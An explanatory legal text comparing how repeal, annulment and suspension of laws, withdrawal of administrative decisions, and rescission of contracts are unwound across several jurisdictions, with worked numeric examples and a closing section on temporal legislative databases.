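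- On 14 September the repeal took effect, according to *Planned Parenthood Arizona v. Mayes*, an encyclopedia article on the case. The attorney general had not enforced the ban in the meantime.

Wisconsin's ban dated from 1849 and had a similar exception. After *Roe* the legislature passed many narrower laws. It banned abortion after viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, and later after 20 weeks. It also set rules on waiting periods, parental consent and public funding. In *Kaul v. Urmanski* (2025), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held 4–3 that these laws had together repealed the old ban by implication. Courts find an implied repeal when later legislation contradicts an older law or replaces it by covering its whole subject.

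The majority argued that a near-total ban would make the later laws almost pointless. A 24-hour waiting period, for example, makes little sense for an operation that is nearly always a crime. One of the laws allows public money to pay for abortions after a reported sexual assault, although the old ban would have punished those abortions. Justice Hagedorn replied in dissent that each of these laws had a clear purpose while *Roe* prevented anything stricter. He also noted that the legislature had raised the old ban's penalty in 2001 and deleted two of its subsections in 2011. The majority attributed the first change to a general sentencing reform and the second to tidying up. These reasons explain the changes, but not why the legislature was still amending a ban it had supposedly replaced, unless the replacement was not yet complete.

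The Wisconsin Supreme Court distinguished the Arizona case by pointing to Arizona's savings clause. Some Wisconsin laws stated that they did not make "otherwise unlawful" abortions lawful, but the majority took those words to protect the 1985 viability law, not the 1849 ban. In both states, the result depended on what the legislature had done after *Roe*, and neither majority held that *Roe* had removed the ban. This fits Mitchell's account, which Hagedorn cited.

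In the same footnote, Hagedorn quoted a treatise that calls unconstitutional state laws "unenforceable or suspended". If the Wisconsin ban was suspended, a doctor who performed an abortion in 1980 did nothing unlawful, but if it was merely unenforceable, she committed a crime that nobody could prosecute at the time. Neither case involved punishment for an abortion performed while *Roe* was in effect, so neither court had to choose between the two. Choosing would also have exposed a gap in the Wisconsin ruling, because the majority never said when the implied repeal was complete.

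### If rule B repealed rule A and B goes, does A return?

Under a town's rule A, a dog licence costs 20 euros, payable every March. On 1 January 2022, rule B repeals A and raises the price to 50 euros. Marta pays 50 euros in 2022, 2023 and 2024. What she owes in March 2025 depends on whether the authorities annul, abrogate or suspend B before then.

**Repeal.** Suppose the legislature repeals B from 1 January 2025 and enacts nothing else. Under section 15 of the UK's Interpretation Act 1978, repealing a law that repealed an earlier one does not revive the earlier law unless the new act says so. Section 108 of title 1 of the US Code sets the same rule for federal statutes. A therefore stays repealed, and Marta pays nothing in 2025. But if she had skipped her 2024 payment, she would still owe it under section 16 of the British act or section 109 of the American title. These are general savings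 clauses, which also cover temporary laws that expire.

English common law once took the opposite view. In the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone wrote that repealing a repealing statute revived the original, even if the new statute didn't say so. Repeal also ended unfinished prosecutions under the old law, and it still can where no savings clause applies. When the Twenty-first Amendment ended Prohibition in December 1933, two men were facing liquor charges in North Carolina. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Chambers* (1934) that the prosecution had to stop, because the federal savings clause covered repeals by Congress but not by constitutional amendment.

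**Annulment.** Suppose instead that a constitutional court annuls B. Under Article 140(6) of Austria's constitution, the laws that B repealed come back into force on the day the annulment takes effect, unless the court decides otherwise. If that day is 1 January 2025, Marta pays 20 euros in March, and her earlier payments normally stand. Under Article 282 of Portugal's constitution, the ruling applies from the day B came into force and restores A from that day. Marta should therefore have paid 60 euros over the three years instead of 150. She might not recover the other 90, because final judgments normally stand and the court can limit the ruling's effects for reasons such as legal certainty.

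Suppose the town suspends B for 2025 only. A remains repealed, so Marta pays nothing that year and 50 euros again in 2026. If B had not repealed A but only made an exception to it, such as a price of 50 euros for large dogs, A would cover large dogs too during the suspension, at 20 euros. If a court had suspended B in December 2021, before the repeal of A took effect, A would have stayed in force.

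| What happens to B | Price for 2022 to 2024 | Price in 2025 | Price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal (UK and US default) | 50 euros | Nothing | Nothing |
| Annulment in Austria | 50 euros | 20 euros | 20 euros |
| Annulment in Portugal | 20 euros | 20 euros | 20 euros |
| Suspension for 2025 | 50 euros | Nothing | 50 euros |

The answers differ because the removal of A was one of B's effects, and that effect was complete on 1 January 2022. Repealing B leaves its past effects in place, including the removal of A. Suspending B only stops it from producing new effects, so A stays removed. A retroactive annulment cancels everything B did, including the removal of A.

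Austria is an exception to this logic. Its annulments take effect ex nunc, which would by itself leave A repealed, so A returns only because the constitution expressly revives it. This avoids a gap that a court, unlike a legislature, cannot fill with a new law. But A may be as defective as B or badly out of date, so there is good reason to let the court prevent its return.

### Italy's refusal to revive an electoral law

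Italian voters can repeal a statute by referendum but cannot enact one. Campaigners tried to use this power against the 2005 electoral law to bring back the 1993 system, which filled three-quarters of the seats from single-member districts. One proposal would have repealed the whole law. The other would have repealed mainly the phrases that amended older laws, such as "is replaced by the following", and left the replacement texts in place.

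The Corte costituzionale, in *Sentenza 13/2012* (2012), blocked both proposals for a referendum to repeal the electoral law. Italy must always have a working electoral law, and the court denied that the 1993 rules would return to fill the gap. It objected that automatic revival assumes a "stratified" legal order, in which repealed laws lie dormant under newer ones, ready to come back. Nobody could then predict what a repeal would bring into force. Revival would also turn a vote to remove one system into a vote for another that the ballot paper did not mention.

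The Corte costituzionale left room for narrow exceptions. An earlier law may return when the court annuls a provision that expressly repealed it, although the court had doubted even this in some rulings. Parliament can also restore a repealed law, normally by saying so expressly.

No provision of Italian law expressly allows or excludes revival, as Marcenò (2011) notes in *Perplessità sull'ammissibilità di un concetto ambiguo*. Curreri, who finds the word "revival" misleading, relies on a 1970 judgment of the same court, according to which repeal confines a rule to events before a certain date rather than extinguishing it. On this view, the old rule still exists and does not need to be revived. The premise is sound, since judges still apply repealed rules to earlier events. But it does not show that removing the later law also removes the cut-off date, and under the 2012 judgment that date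 is final. In 2014 the court annulled central parts of the 2005 law and kept the remainder as a working proportional system instead of restoring the rules of 1993.

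## What happens to a permit or payment when an authority takes back its decision?

Repealing a town's rule on dog licences affects every dog owner there, but most decisions by public authorities are narrower. A building permit or a grant concerns one person, who may have relied on it to build, spend money or hire staff before the authority takes it back. German law calls such a decision an administrative act, defined in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's translation, *Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG)*, as a measure "to regulate an individual case". The authority can usually take its decision back without asking a court or a parliament, so legislatures and courts have limited when it may do so and decided who bears the loss.

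### Withdrawal and revocation in Germany

Under the German Administrative Procedure Act, how an authority can take back a decision depends largely on whether the decision was lawful when it was made. Section 48 lets the authority withdraw an unlawful decision, either from the beginning or only for the future. Section 49 lets it revoke a lawful one, normally only for the future. "Revocation" therefore has a narrower meaning here than in the lunch example. The authority may use either power even after the deadline for an appeal has passed and the recipient can no longer contest the decision.

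Section 48 protects people who received a benefit, but it treats payments and permits differently. An authority may not withdraw an unlawful grant of money so far as the recipient relied on it and her reliance outweighs the public interest in withdrawal. Reliance normally deserves protection if she has spent the money or made commitments that she cannot reasonably undo.

An authority may withdraw an unlawful building permit even from an owner who relied on it, but it must then compensate her if she applies in time. If she has spent 30,000 euros on foundations and the permit was worth 80,000 to her, she receives 30,000. If the permit was worth only 20,000, she receives 20,000, because the compensation cannot exceed what keeping the permit was worth to her. Treating permits differently from grants is justified because letting someone keep a grant costs the public a fixed sum, whereas an unlawful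 building may stand on a flood plain for decades.

A recipient cannot claim protection for her reliance if she:

- obtained the decision by deception, threats or bribery;
- gave information that was wrong or incomplete in an important respect, even if she believed it;
- knew that the decision was unlawful, or failed to notice through gross negligence.

The authority has one year to withdraw the decision after it learns of the facts that justify doing so. An official who discovers a mistake six years after the decision can therefore still act on it. This time limit does not apply if someone used deception, threats or bribery to obtain the decision.

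To revoke a lawful benefit, the authority needs one of five grounds:

- A statute or the decision itself allows revocation.
- The recipient has not met an obligation attached to the benefit.
- The facts have changed so that the authority could now refuse the benefit, and leaving it in place would harm the public interest.
- The law has changed with the same result, and the recipient has not yet used the benefit.
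- Revocation would prevent or end serious harm to the common good.

On the last three grounds, the recipient may have done nothing wrong, and she can claim compensation for protected reliance. Revocation works only for the future, with one exception. An authority that paid money for a particular purpose may revoke the grant retroactively if the recipient spends the money on something else, leaves it unspent for too long or breaches a condition.

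When an authority takes back a grant retroactively, section 49a requires the recipient to repay the money with interest. The amount depends on the civil-law rules on unjust enrichment, so she can sometimes argue that the money is gone and has left her no richer. She loses that defence if she knew of the circumstances that led to the withdrawal, or didn't know of them because she was grossly negligent. Bavaria's procedure act (Gesetze Bayern, *BayVwVfG*) has the same rule.

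### A grant of 50,000 euros

A bakery receives a lump sum of 50,000 euros to hire and train two apprentices. The owner has spent 30,000 euros on course fees and wages when the authority asks for the money back.

**The authority made an honest mistake.** The scheme covers only towns with fewer than 20,000 residents, and an official misread the population figures. The grant was unlawful, but the owner told the truth and had no reason to suspect an error. She can normally keep the 30,000 euros she has spent, so the authority can withdraw only the remaining 20,000. If she has also signed a contract she cannot cancel for a 5,000-euro course, she repays 15,000.

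**The owner made a false statement.** The scheme covers only firms with fewer than ten employees, and she wrote "eight" when she knew she had 25. The authority withdraws the whole grant from the beginning. She owes 50,000 euros plus interest, even though she has already spent 30,000 of it.

The result is in between if she misunderstood how to count part-time staff but was not grossly negligent. The authority can withdraw the whole grant because her information was still wrong, but she can argue under section 49a that the 30,000 euros have not left her any richer. This works only if she would not have hired the apprentices without the grant. Otherwise, the grant saved her money she would have spent on their wages.

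**The grant was lawful, but policy has changed.** A new government would rather spend the money on housing. A change of policy is not among the five grounds, so the authority can revoke the grant only if it reserved the right to do so. Even then, the revocation would apply only to the future, so the authority could stop later instalments but could not recover a lump sum already paid. The owner therefore keeps the 50,000 euros, but she must spend the remaining 20,000 on the apprentices. If she buys a van with it, the authority can demand that part back.

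### Fixed deadlines in France and Italy

The French distinction between retroactive *retrait* and *abrogation* matters less when a decision has given someone rights. According to the textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général*, an authority acting on its own initiative may normally use either power only if the decision was unlawful, and only within four months of making it. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, introduced the four-month limit for *retrait* in its *Ternon* ruling of 2001. Before then, according to the *Revue générale du droit*, authorities could withdraw an unlawful decision for as long as someone could still challenge it in court.

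The four-month limit also applies to decisions that grant a financial benefit, because such decisions create rights, as the Conseil d'État held in *Conseil d'Etat, 6 novembre 2002, Mme X* (2002). In that case, a French mayor granted an employee a pay supplement in August 1992 to which she was not entitled, then withdrew it ten months later at the insistence of the prefect, the central government's local representative. The limit protects only decisions, so a recipient cannot rely on it if she reports that she no longer qualifies and the office keeps paying her by mistake.

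An authority has three months to withdraw a development permit. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government gives the example of a permit issued eight months earlier, which the authority can withdraw only if the holder asks. An authority can withdraw a decision at any time if it was obtained by fraud, or a subsidy if the recipient broke its conditions. In 2018 the Conseil d'État allowed the national housing agency to take back an entire renovation grant, although only some of the invoices were irregular.

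If a French court annuls a withdrawal as unlawful, the original decision takes effect again from the date of the judgment. The authority does not get another four months to withdraw that decision, even if it was unlawful too, but third parties such as neighbours get a new chance to challenge it.

Under Italian law, an authority can annul its own unlawful decision (*annullamento d'ufficio*), normally with retroactive effect. It can also end a decision for the future (*revoca*) for public-interest reasons or because circumstances have changed. People harmed by a *revoca* are entitled to compensation. *Legge 2 dicembre 2025, n. 182* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) shortened the deadline for annulling permits and economic benefits from twelve months to six, with effect from 18 December 2025.

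Demetri (2026), in *Tendenze del diritto amministrativo generale*, sees the change as part of a wider move towards stable decisions, but adds that tax law has not followed. Italy's Court of Cassation still treats the power to tax as permanent, so the tax authority may correct and reissue an assessment until the ordinary time limit expires or a judgment becomes final.

In June 2025, Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the twelve-month limit on annulment in a case about a painting. Officials had certified that the painting could leave the country, then annulled the certificate six years later. The court said in *La previsione del termine di un anno per annullare d'ufficio un provvedimento* (2025) that the limit did not harm the public interest in protecting cultural heritage. The limit would not have applied if someone had misrepresented the facts, but the court noted that the country's highest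 administrative court had found no full proof of this.

If the bakery had received its grant under each of these systems and spent 30,000 euros by the time the authority acted, its owner would have to repay the following amounts:

| What happened | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority's mistake, corrected after two months | 20,000 euros | 50,000 euros | Up to 50,000 euros |
| Authority's mistake, corrected after eight months | 20,000 euros | Nothing | Nothing |
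| Deliberate false statement, discovered after eight months | 50,000 euros | 50,000 euros | 50,000 euros |
| Lawful grant, changed policy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The French deadline is easy to apply, but it takes no account of whether the owner has spent the money. She may have to repay the whole sum in the third month after spending it all, yet can keep it in the fifth even if she hasn't spent any. German law follows her actual reliance more closely, but it leaves her unsure for years whether she may keep the rest.

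### When EU law overrides reliance

In *Algera and Others v Common Assembly* (1957), a dispute over staff appointments at a forerunner of the European Parliament, the European Court of Justice had to decide when an institution could take back a decision. The treaty had no rule on this, so the court drew on the laws of the member states. It held that an institution cannot in principle withdraw a lawful decision that gives someone rights. It can withdraw an unlawful one, but only within a reasonable time.

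Later judgments also protected people who had relied on a decision. In January 1991 the European Parliament awarded Henri de Compte, a former accounting officer, about 9.1 million Belgian francs (some 227,000 euros) for an occupational disease. A medical committee had traced his illness to the stress of being accused of irregularities in the accounts. Less than three months later the Parliament revoked the award, reasoning that an illness is occupational only if it arises from the lawful performance of one's duties. In *Henri de Compte v European Parliament* (1997), the court annulled the revocation because de Compte had given no false information and could trust the award from the day he was notified of it, despite the Parliament's later warnings that the award might be unlawful.

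Four weeks earlier, the same court had been much less generous to a company. In 1982 rising electricity prices threatened Alcan's aluminium plant in Ludwigshafen, and the state government of Rhineland-Palatinate offered 8 million marks to save 330 jobs. EU law requires governments to notify the European Commission of such aid and wait for its approval. The state paid the first half in June 1983 without doing so. It paid the second half two days after learning that the Commission had opened a formal investigation. The Commission ordered recovery in December 1985, but the state did not revoke the grants until September 1989.

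Alcan had three defences under German law, and the court rejected all of them in *Land Rheinland-Pfalz v Alcan Deutschland GmbH* (1997):

- **The one-year limit had passed.** The court answered that such a limit ends uncertainty about what an authority will decide. Once the Commission had ordered recovery, the German authorities had nothing left to decide.
- **The government had practically forced the money on the company before an election.** The court held that a diligent business can check whether the authorities have followed the approval procedure. Alcan therefore had no legitimate expectation of keeping the aid, however badly the government had behaved.
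- **The money had gone on electricity.** The court observed that this is normal, because aid usually goes to struggling companies. A company may also still benefit from having survived, for example by keeping its place in the market.

Germany's Constitutional Court accepted this narrow view of reliance in 2000, as Soltész, Weiß and Werner (2022) report in *The German Federal Constitutional Court determines that the principle of legitimate expectations*.

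The result is hard on Alcan, which had to repay money that its own government had urged it to take. But the German rules on reliance are based on the assumption that the authority wants its money back and the recipient needs protection from it. Here both the government and Alcan wanted the company to keep the aid, at the expense of its competitors. If a missed deadline could prevent recovery, any government could protect unlawful aid by doing nothing for a year. De Compte's award carried no such risk, and the court found no public interest that outweighed his interest in keeping it.

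### If a zoning plan falls, does the building permit fall too?

A permit may have no defect of its own but rest on a general regulation that a court later annuls. The permit is then a dependent effect of the regulation, like the free council house that followed from the status of "needy person". In Bucharest, courts annulled zoning plans under which the city's districts had issued building permits. This left thousands of people unsure whether their permits were safe, according to CEE Legal Matters' *The Constitutional Court of Romania Definitively Settles the Issue of Building Permits*.

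Ciobanu's *Inaplicabilitatea art. 1 alin. (6) din Legea contenciosului administrativ* (2024) explains that in Romania, when an authority revokes its own general regulation, the revocation works ex nunc (only for the future) and does not affect completed legal relations. If a court annuls the regulation instead, Article 23 of the Administrative Litigation Act provides that the judgment binds everyone but has force only for the future, which seems to leave existing permits in place. However, the High Court of Cassation and Justice held in Decision 10/2015 that the annulment also affects individual decisions that someone is already challenging in court when the judgment is published. Redacţia Pro Lege's *Neconstituţionalitate* (2025) reproduces both texts.

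The High Court relied partly on a parallel with rulings that a law is unconstitutional, which also benefit people whose cases are still open, such as Clara, the German shopkeeper who challenged the sign levy. But Clara was challenging a burden on herself, and nobody had built anything in reliance on her having to pay. The person who challenges a building permit is often a neighbour, and if the permit falls, the owner bears the loss and may have already built half the house.

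In Decision 208/2025, published in July 2025, a majority of Romania's Constitutional Court held that the High Court's interpretation was unconstitutional. The Ombudsman had brought the case. Writing for BRCC, the lawyers Andreea Stoica and Mircea Vasile explain that the interpretation forced judges to annul every such permit, whatever the circumstances. The court thought this undermined legal certainty for people who had trusted in good faith that their permits were lawful. Judges must now examine each permit and its effects, and weigh the public and private interests.

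Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling protects permit holders. A CEE Legal Matters article, published after the court's press release in April, presents the issue as definitively settled in their favour. Stoica and Vasile warn that permits issued before the annulment do not automatically remain valid either. Their reading fits the decision better, because judges would have nothing to weigh if every permit remained valid.

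This leaves an owner unsure whether to keep building while a case is pending. Section 50 of the German act is harsher but clearer. If a neighbour has challenged her permit and the authority annuls it in the neighbour's favour during those proceedings, the usual protections for reliance do not apply, so she builds at her own risk until the challenge is over.

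## What must be given back when a contract is rescinded or terminated?

A public authority that takes back a grant usually wants its money back and has nothing to return. When a sale is rescinded or terminated after delivery and payment, the buyer has the goods and the seller has the price, so both may have to give something back. What they owe each other depends first on why the contract ended.

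Rescission undoes a contract from the start because one side's consent was flawed, for example by a false statement, undue pressure or a mistake. Each side then returns what it received. Termination for breach ends a sound contract because one side has seriously failed to perform it. As with treaties, it releases both sides from further performance but leaves accrued rights in place. Suppose a builder hires a crane for 1,000 pounds a month and stops paying in March. The owner can terminate in April, collect the March fee, and claim damages for the lost months of hire.

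Rescission therefore resembles annulment, and termination resembles abrogation. But after a breach, some legal systems also require both sides to return everything they received, and no system can make them return something that no longer exists.

### Two meanings of "rescission"

English lawyers long used "rescission" for termination as well, and Michael and Renee Johnson nearly lost their damages because of the confusion. In November 1973 Adeline Agnew agreed to buy their country property for 117,000 pounds, then failed to complete the purchase. The Johnsons obtained a court order requiring her to do so, but their mortgage lenders repossessed the property and sold it. The Johnsons then asked the court to end the contract and award them damages.

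Under a line of cases going back to 1879, a seller who "rescinded" a contract for land could not also claim damages for its breach. That makes sense only if the contract never existed, because nobody can break a promise that was never binding.

The House of Lords rejected those cases in *Johnson v Agnew* (1980). Lord Wilberforce limited rescission from the beginning to grounds such as fraud, mistake and lack of consent, in a speech printed in Estates Gazette's *Johnson and another v Agnew*. A contract that ends because of a breach did exist, so the injured party can still sue on it. The Johnsons received damages assessed as of 3 April 1975, when the lenders' first sale made it impossible for Agnew to buy the whole property.

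The distinction can also work against the injured party. Mondaq (2012) reports a case in which a seller's breach had, in the trial judge's view, made a property worthless to its buyer. The judge refused rescission but awarded damages equal to the full price, on condition that the buyer return the property, which had nearly the same effect as rescission. The Court of Appeal, applying *Johnson v Agnew*, agreed that the buyer could not rescind and held that the judge had calculated the damages wrongly.

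### Giving things back after a breach

German law has separate rules for three situations, all in Gesetze im Internet's *German Civil Code*:

- **Avoidance (section 142)** corresponds to rescission. If someone avoids a contract because of a mistake, deception or threats, it counts as void from the outset. The rules on unjust enrichment then govern what each side returns. They include the bakery owner's defence that the money has left her no richer.
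- **Withdrawal (section 346)** typically follows a serious breach. Each side returns what it received, along with the benefits of using it. A buyer who has resold the goods must normally pay their value, and the calculation starts from the agreed price.
- **Termination for a compelling reason (section 314)** ends continuing contracts, such as a franchise or a gym membership. It works only for the future, so a member who leaves in June cannot reclaim her fees for the spring.

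Withdrawal requires the parties to return what they have already received, even though nothing was wrong with the contract when they made it. The buyer returns the goods, recovers the price and may still claim damages for the breach. Until 2002 German law made the injured party choose between withdrawal and damages, much as the older English cases did.

The Vienna Sales Convention of 1980, which governs many international sales of goods, also combines returns with damages. It calls ending a contract for a serious breach "avoidance", although in translations of the German code that word refers to flawed consent. Article 81 releases both sides from further performance but preserves claims for damages and clauses on settling disputes. It also lets each side demand back whatever it supplied or paid. If both must return something, they do so at the same time, so neither has to trust the other.

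Lawyers have argued over whether such an avoidance works backward or forward. In *Effects of Avoidance*, Liu (2005) treats release from future obligations and restitution of past performance as separate effects. Bridge (2008) writes in *Consequences of Avoidance of the Contract*, an opinion for a private council of experts on the Convention, that nobody needs to settle the question because the Convention states the effects explicitly. Bridge describes the return of the goods as a modified resale to the seller. This account is better than either label because it explains how a contract can remain a source of rights while the parties reverse its main exchange.

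Article 84 also covers what each side gained in the meantime. The seller must pay interest on the price from the day of payment, even if the money earned nothing. The buyer owes only the actual benefits of using the goods, minus costs, and in Bridge's view the seller has to prove them. This is hard when a machine has contributed to a factory's profits for years. Bridge knew of no decided case that had put a figure on such benefits.

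If the goods are damaged or destroyed while the buyer still has them, Bridge would place the loss on the buyer, because he can insure them most easily. A court decision described by UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, put the risk of the return journey on the seller, whose breach had made the journey necessary.

### From exact return to a fair adjustment in money

Under the old common law, a buyer could rescind only if he could give back exactly what he had received. The separate courts of equity were less strict. In *Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate Co* (1878), a syndicate led by the banker Émile Erlanger had bought the lease of a Caribbean phosphate island for £55,000. It sold the lease for £110,000 to a company it had set up, without properly telling the investors. The company had already mined some phosphate, but the House of Lords still allowed it to rescind. Lord Blackburn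 explained that equity could account for profits and make allowance for deterioration, as long as the result was "practically just".

A car buyer benefited from this approach in *Salt v Stratstone* (2015). Mr Salt bought a Cadillac that the dealer had wrongly described as brand new. He first tried to rescind more than three years later, according to CMS's *Court of Appeal clarifies when damages are recoverable in lieu of rescission*. The Court of Appeal let him return the car for a full refund of £21,895, replacing the trial judge's award of £3,250 in damages. The dealer could have asked for a deduction for use and depreciation, but it had to prove the amount and had not done so. *Rescission for Misrepresentation* (2016) notes that a fall in the value of the thing sold does not prevent rescission.

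The High Court applied the same reasoning in *Patarkatsishvili v Woodward-Fisher* (2025), a dispute over a moth infestation in a London mansion. A couple bought the house in May 2019 for 32.5 million pounds. The seller, William Woodward-Fisher, had not disclosed two pest-control reports about the infestation, and the judge found that he had knowingly given false answers to the buyers' enquiries. The moths were living in the wool insulation, and the buyers had to open up walls and ceilings to remove it.

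Woodward-Fisher argued that nobody could restore the original position. He had used the price to pay off debts and buy another house, and his assets came to 20 million pounds at most. The judge replied that the requirement of return protects the person who must take the property back. The buyers had to be able to return the mansion, but they could decide for themselves whether to risk getting back less than they had paid. They had put in wooden floors and new furniture, but the valuers agreed that the house was still worth 32.5 million pounds.

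Woodward-Fisher could not raise the money without selling the house, and he could not sell it until he owned it again. The court therefore ordered the buyers to return the house first, subject to a lien that secures their claim against the proceeds when he sells it. From what he owed them, it deducted 1,092,000 pounds for each year they had had the use of the house, or about 6.3 million by the date of the judgment. Woodward-Fisher also had to pay interest and damages for the fraud, including 3.7 million pounds for the tax on the purchase. The judge knew of no earlier case that had ordered a return on quite these terms.

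### Work that nobody can return

This flexibility is harder to apply to services, because an employee cannot take back her work. The Delaware Supreme Court faced this problem in December 2025 in a case about Elon Musk's pay as chief executive of Tesla. In 2018 the company granted him share options in 12 parts, each tied to targets for its market value and operations. He met all the targets. A lower court later found that the grant involved breaches of fiduciary duty, the duty to put the company's interests first, and cancelled the entire grant.

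The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's whole pay package. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package* (2025) reports that the judges had "varying views" on whether anyone had breached a duty but agreed that rescission was the wrong remedy, because it would have left six years of work unpaid. The shareholder who brought the case argued that the large rise in the value of Musk's existing Tesla shares was payment enough. The court disagreed because those gains came from grants made in 2009 and 2012. It also held that the defendants did not have to prove that the parties could be returned to their original position, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s 2018 Compensation Grant* (2025).

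The shareholder won one dollar in nominal damages. A court can sometimes award rescissory damages, which are money in place of a return that is no longer possible, but Business Law Today's *Current Month (December 2025)* (2025) points out that he had not asked for them. The judges therefore had to choose between no pay for six years and the full package, neither of which is an estimate of what the work was worth.

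In *O'Sullivan v Management Agency and Music* (1985), the English Court of Appeal set aside Gilbert O'Sullivan's contracts with his manager's companies because of undue influence. He had signed them as a young and unknown singer, without independent advice. The court made the companies hand over their profits but let them keep reasonable pay for their work, including some profit.

Andrew Burrows, now a UK Supreme Court judge, once wrote that it is nonsense to call a return impossible when a court can always put a price on the benefit. This is a sound objection to refusing rescission outright, but the price may be very uncertain for the work of a singer's manager, and even more so for that of a chief executive whose company grew as fast as Tesla. German courts do without this valuation in employment cases. If an employee has already started work when her employer avoids the contract because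 of deception, the avoidance normally takes effect only for the future, and she keeps the wages she has earned.

### Affirmation, delay and later buyers

A person who learns that she may rescind a contract must choose whether to keep it. If she lets the other side know that she is keeping it, she has affirmed it and can no longer rescind. Woodward-Fisher argued that the couple had affirmed the contract by staying in the mansion after finding the pest-control reports. The court disagreed, because they might still have been deciding and he knew nothing about what they were doing.

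Long delay can also end the right to rescind. In *Leaf v International Galleries* (1950), a gallery honestly but wrongly told a buyer that a painting was by Constable, and he learned the truth five years later. The Court of Appeal held that he was too late to rescind, partly because a buyer of goods has only a reasonable time to reject them. The High Court declined to apply that reasoning to land. It asked whether the delay had made rescission unfair, and found that a delay of seven and a half months had harmed nobody.

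A contract obtained by fraud remains valid until the victim rescinds it, so the fraudster can meanwhile pass good title to an innocent buyer. In January 1960, Mr Caldwell sold his car to a man who paid with a worthless cheque and disappeared. Caldwell went to the police and the Automobile Association on 13 January, and a finance company bought the car in good faith two days later. The Court of Appeal held that Caldwell had rescinded the contract before the finance company bought the car, even though he could not reach the fraudster to tell him, so the company did not get good title (judgment published by BAILII, a database of British and Irish law).

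This is hard to defend, since the finance company had no way of knowing about a visit to the police. In 1966 an official law reform committee recommended protecting innocent buyers until the victim had notified the other party to the contract. German law protects them even after that, if the original owner handed the goods over voluntarily.

A recent English case shows how a right to recover property can become a right to money. In 2010 the Orchards sold their home to a company and rented it back. The company lacked the necessary authorisation, so a financial services statute entitled them to recover the house. In 2013 the company sold it to Daljit Dhillon, who by then owned all the company's shares. Solicitors Journal's *Dhillon v Orchard* reports that in 2026 the Court of Appeal refused to let the Orchards recover it from her. Under the statute, once property has passed to a third party,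 the original owners can claim only its value when they transferred it, and only from the company. The statute has no test for what a later buyer knew, even one as closely connected to the company as Dhillon. The case did not involve rescission, which can bind some later buyers.

### A printing press bought for 10,000 euros

A printer buys a used press for 10,000 euros under a contract governed by English law. The contract states that the press has run for 500 hours, but the dealer knows that the true figure is 5,000. The press would be worth 12,000 euros if it had run for only 500 hours, but it is worth 8,000. The printer uses it for two years, which is worth 1,000 euros a year to him, then resells it for 6,000 and only afterwards learns the true hours.

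If the printer still had the press, rescission for misrepresentation would require him to return it and the dealer to repay 8,000 euros, the price of 10,000 less 2,000 for two years' use. Since he has sold it, a court that insists on the return of the press itself would refuse rescission. A court that accepts money instead would also deduct the 6,000 he sold it for, so the dealer would pay him 2,000. With the resale money, he would then have 8,000 euros and would have had two years' use worth 2,000, so he would have lost nothing overall. Damages for fraud would also be 2,000 euros, the difference between the price and the press's true value.

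**Termination for breach.** After two years the printer has accepted the press and can no longer reject it, so he cannot reverse the sale. He can still claim damages for the false promise about the hours. These put him where he would have been if the promise had been true, so he receives 4,000 euros, the difference between 12,000 and 8,000. He also keeps the proceeds of the resale.

**Avoidance under the Vienna Sales Convention.** If the Convention applied instead, the printer would normally have had to complain within two years of delivery, but a dealer who knew the truth cannot rely on that limit. The resale is a bigger obstacle to avoidance. Article 82 generally preserves the right to avoid if the buyer sold the goods in the normal course of business before he could have discovered the defect. A printer who sells an old press may not meet that test, because he does not trade in presses.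 If he meets it, the dealer repays 10,000 euros, and the printer gives credit for 8,000 and can also claim damages for the lost bargain. If he fails the test, he cannot avoid the contract, but Article 83 preserves his claim for damages.

| Claim | If he still has the press | After reselling it for 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescission in England | Returns it and receives 8,000 | Receives 2,000, if the court accepts money instead |
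| Damages for breach in England | Keeps it and receives 4,000 | Receives 4,000 |
| Avoidance under the Convention | Returns it and receives 8,000 plus damages | Receives 2,000 plus damages, if Article 82 allows |

The figures leave out interest. At a simple rate of 3% a year, a dealer who had to repay the price under the Convention would owe another 600 euros for the two years.

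## How do legislative databases record a change that reaches into the past?

A court has to know which rules applied on the day in question before it can order anyone to give something back. Lawyers and officials usually look this up in a legislative database. A repeal is easy to record there because an editor only has to add an end date, but an annulment is harder because it changes which rules applied on past dates.

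Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues, in *Variants of Temporal Defeasible Logics for Modelling Norm Modifications*, illustrated the problem in 2007 with a law from 2001 that an authority annuls in 2005. If someone asks in 2007 which laws were in force in 2001, the annulled law should not appear, because legally it was never there. If she asks from the standpoint of 2001, it should appear, because nobody had annulled it yet. A repeal in 2005 that works only for the future creates no such split:

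| What happened in 2005 | In force in 2001, as seen in 2001? | In force in 2001, as seen in 2007? |
|---|---|---|
| Annulment | Yes | No |
| Repeal | Yes | Yes |

If the law imposed a tax, a taxpayer who wants a refund relies on the 2007 view, while an official accused of collecting the tax without authority relies on the 2001 view. A database that stores one start date and one end date for each law can show only one of these views. Deleting the law in 2005 permanently erases the 2001 view, and giving it an end date of 2005 makes the annulment look like a repeal. The database therefore needs two time axes, one for when a rule holds and one for what the record showed at a given moment.

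### Valid time and transaction time

Database researchers call the first axis valid time, the time when a fact is true in the world, and the second transaction time, the time during which the database contains that fact. When the legislature passes the law in 2001, the editor enters it as in force from 2001 with no end date. In 2005 she closes that entry without erasing it, so anyone can still see what the database contained in 2003. She then adds a new entry showing the law in force from 2001 to 2005 if it was repealed, but adds no new period in force if it was annulled.

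Grandi, Mandreoli and Tiberio (2005), in *Temporal modelling and management of normative documents in XML format*, built a prototype for Italian legislation that uses four times:

- **Publication time** is the date on which the official journal publishes the law. It never changes.
- **Validity time** is the period when the law is in force, which in Italy usually starts 15 days after publication.
- **Efficacy time** is the period when officials and judges can apply the law to a concrete case.
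- **Transaction time** is the period when the computer system holds a given version.

Italy's euro laws show why validity and efficacy need separate dates. Parliament passed several in 2000 and 2001 that were soon in force, but some of their provisions took effect only in 2002, and it amended some of these before they applied.

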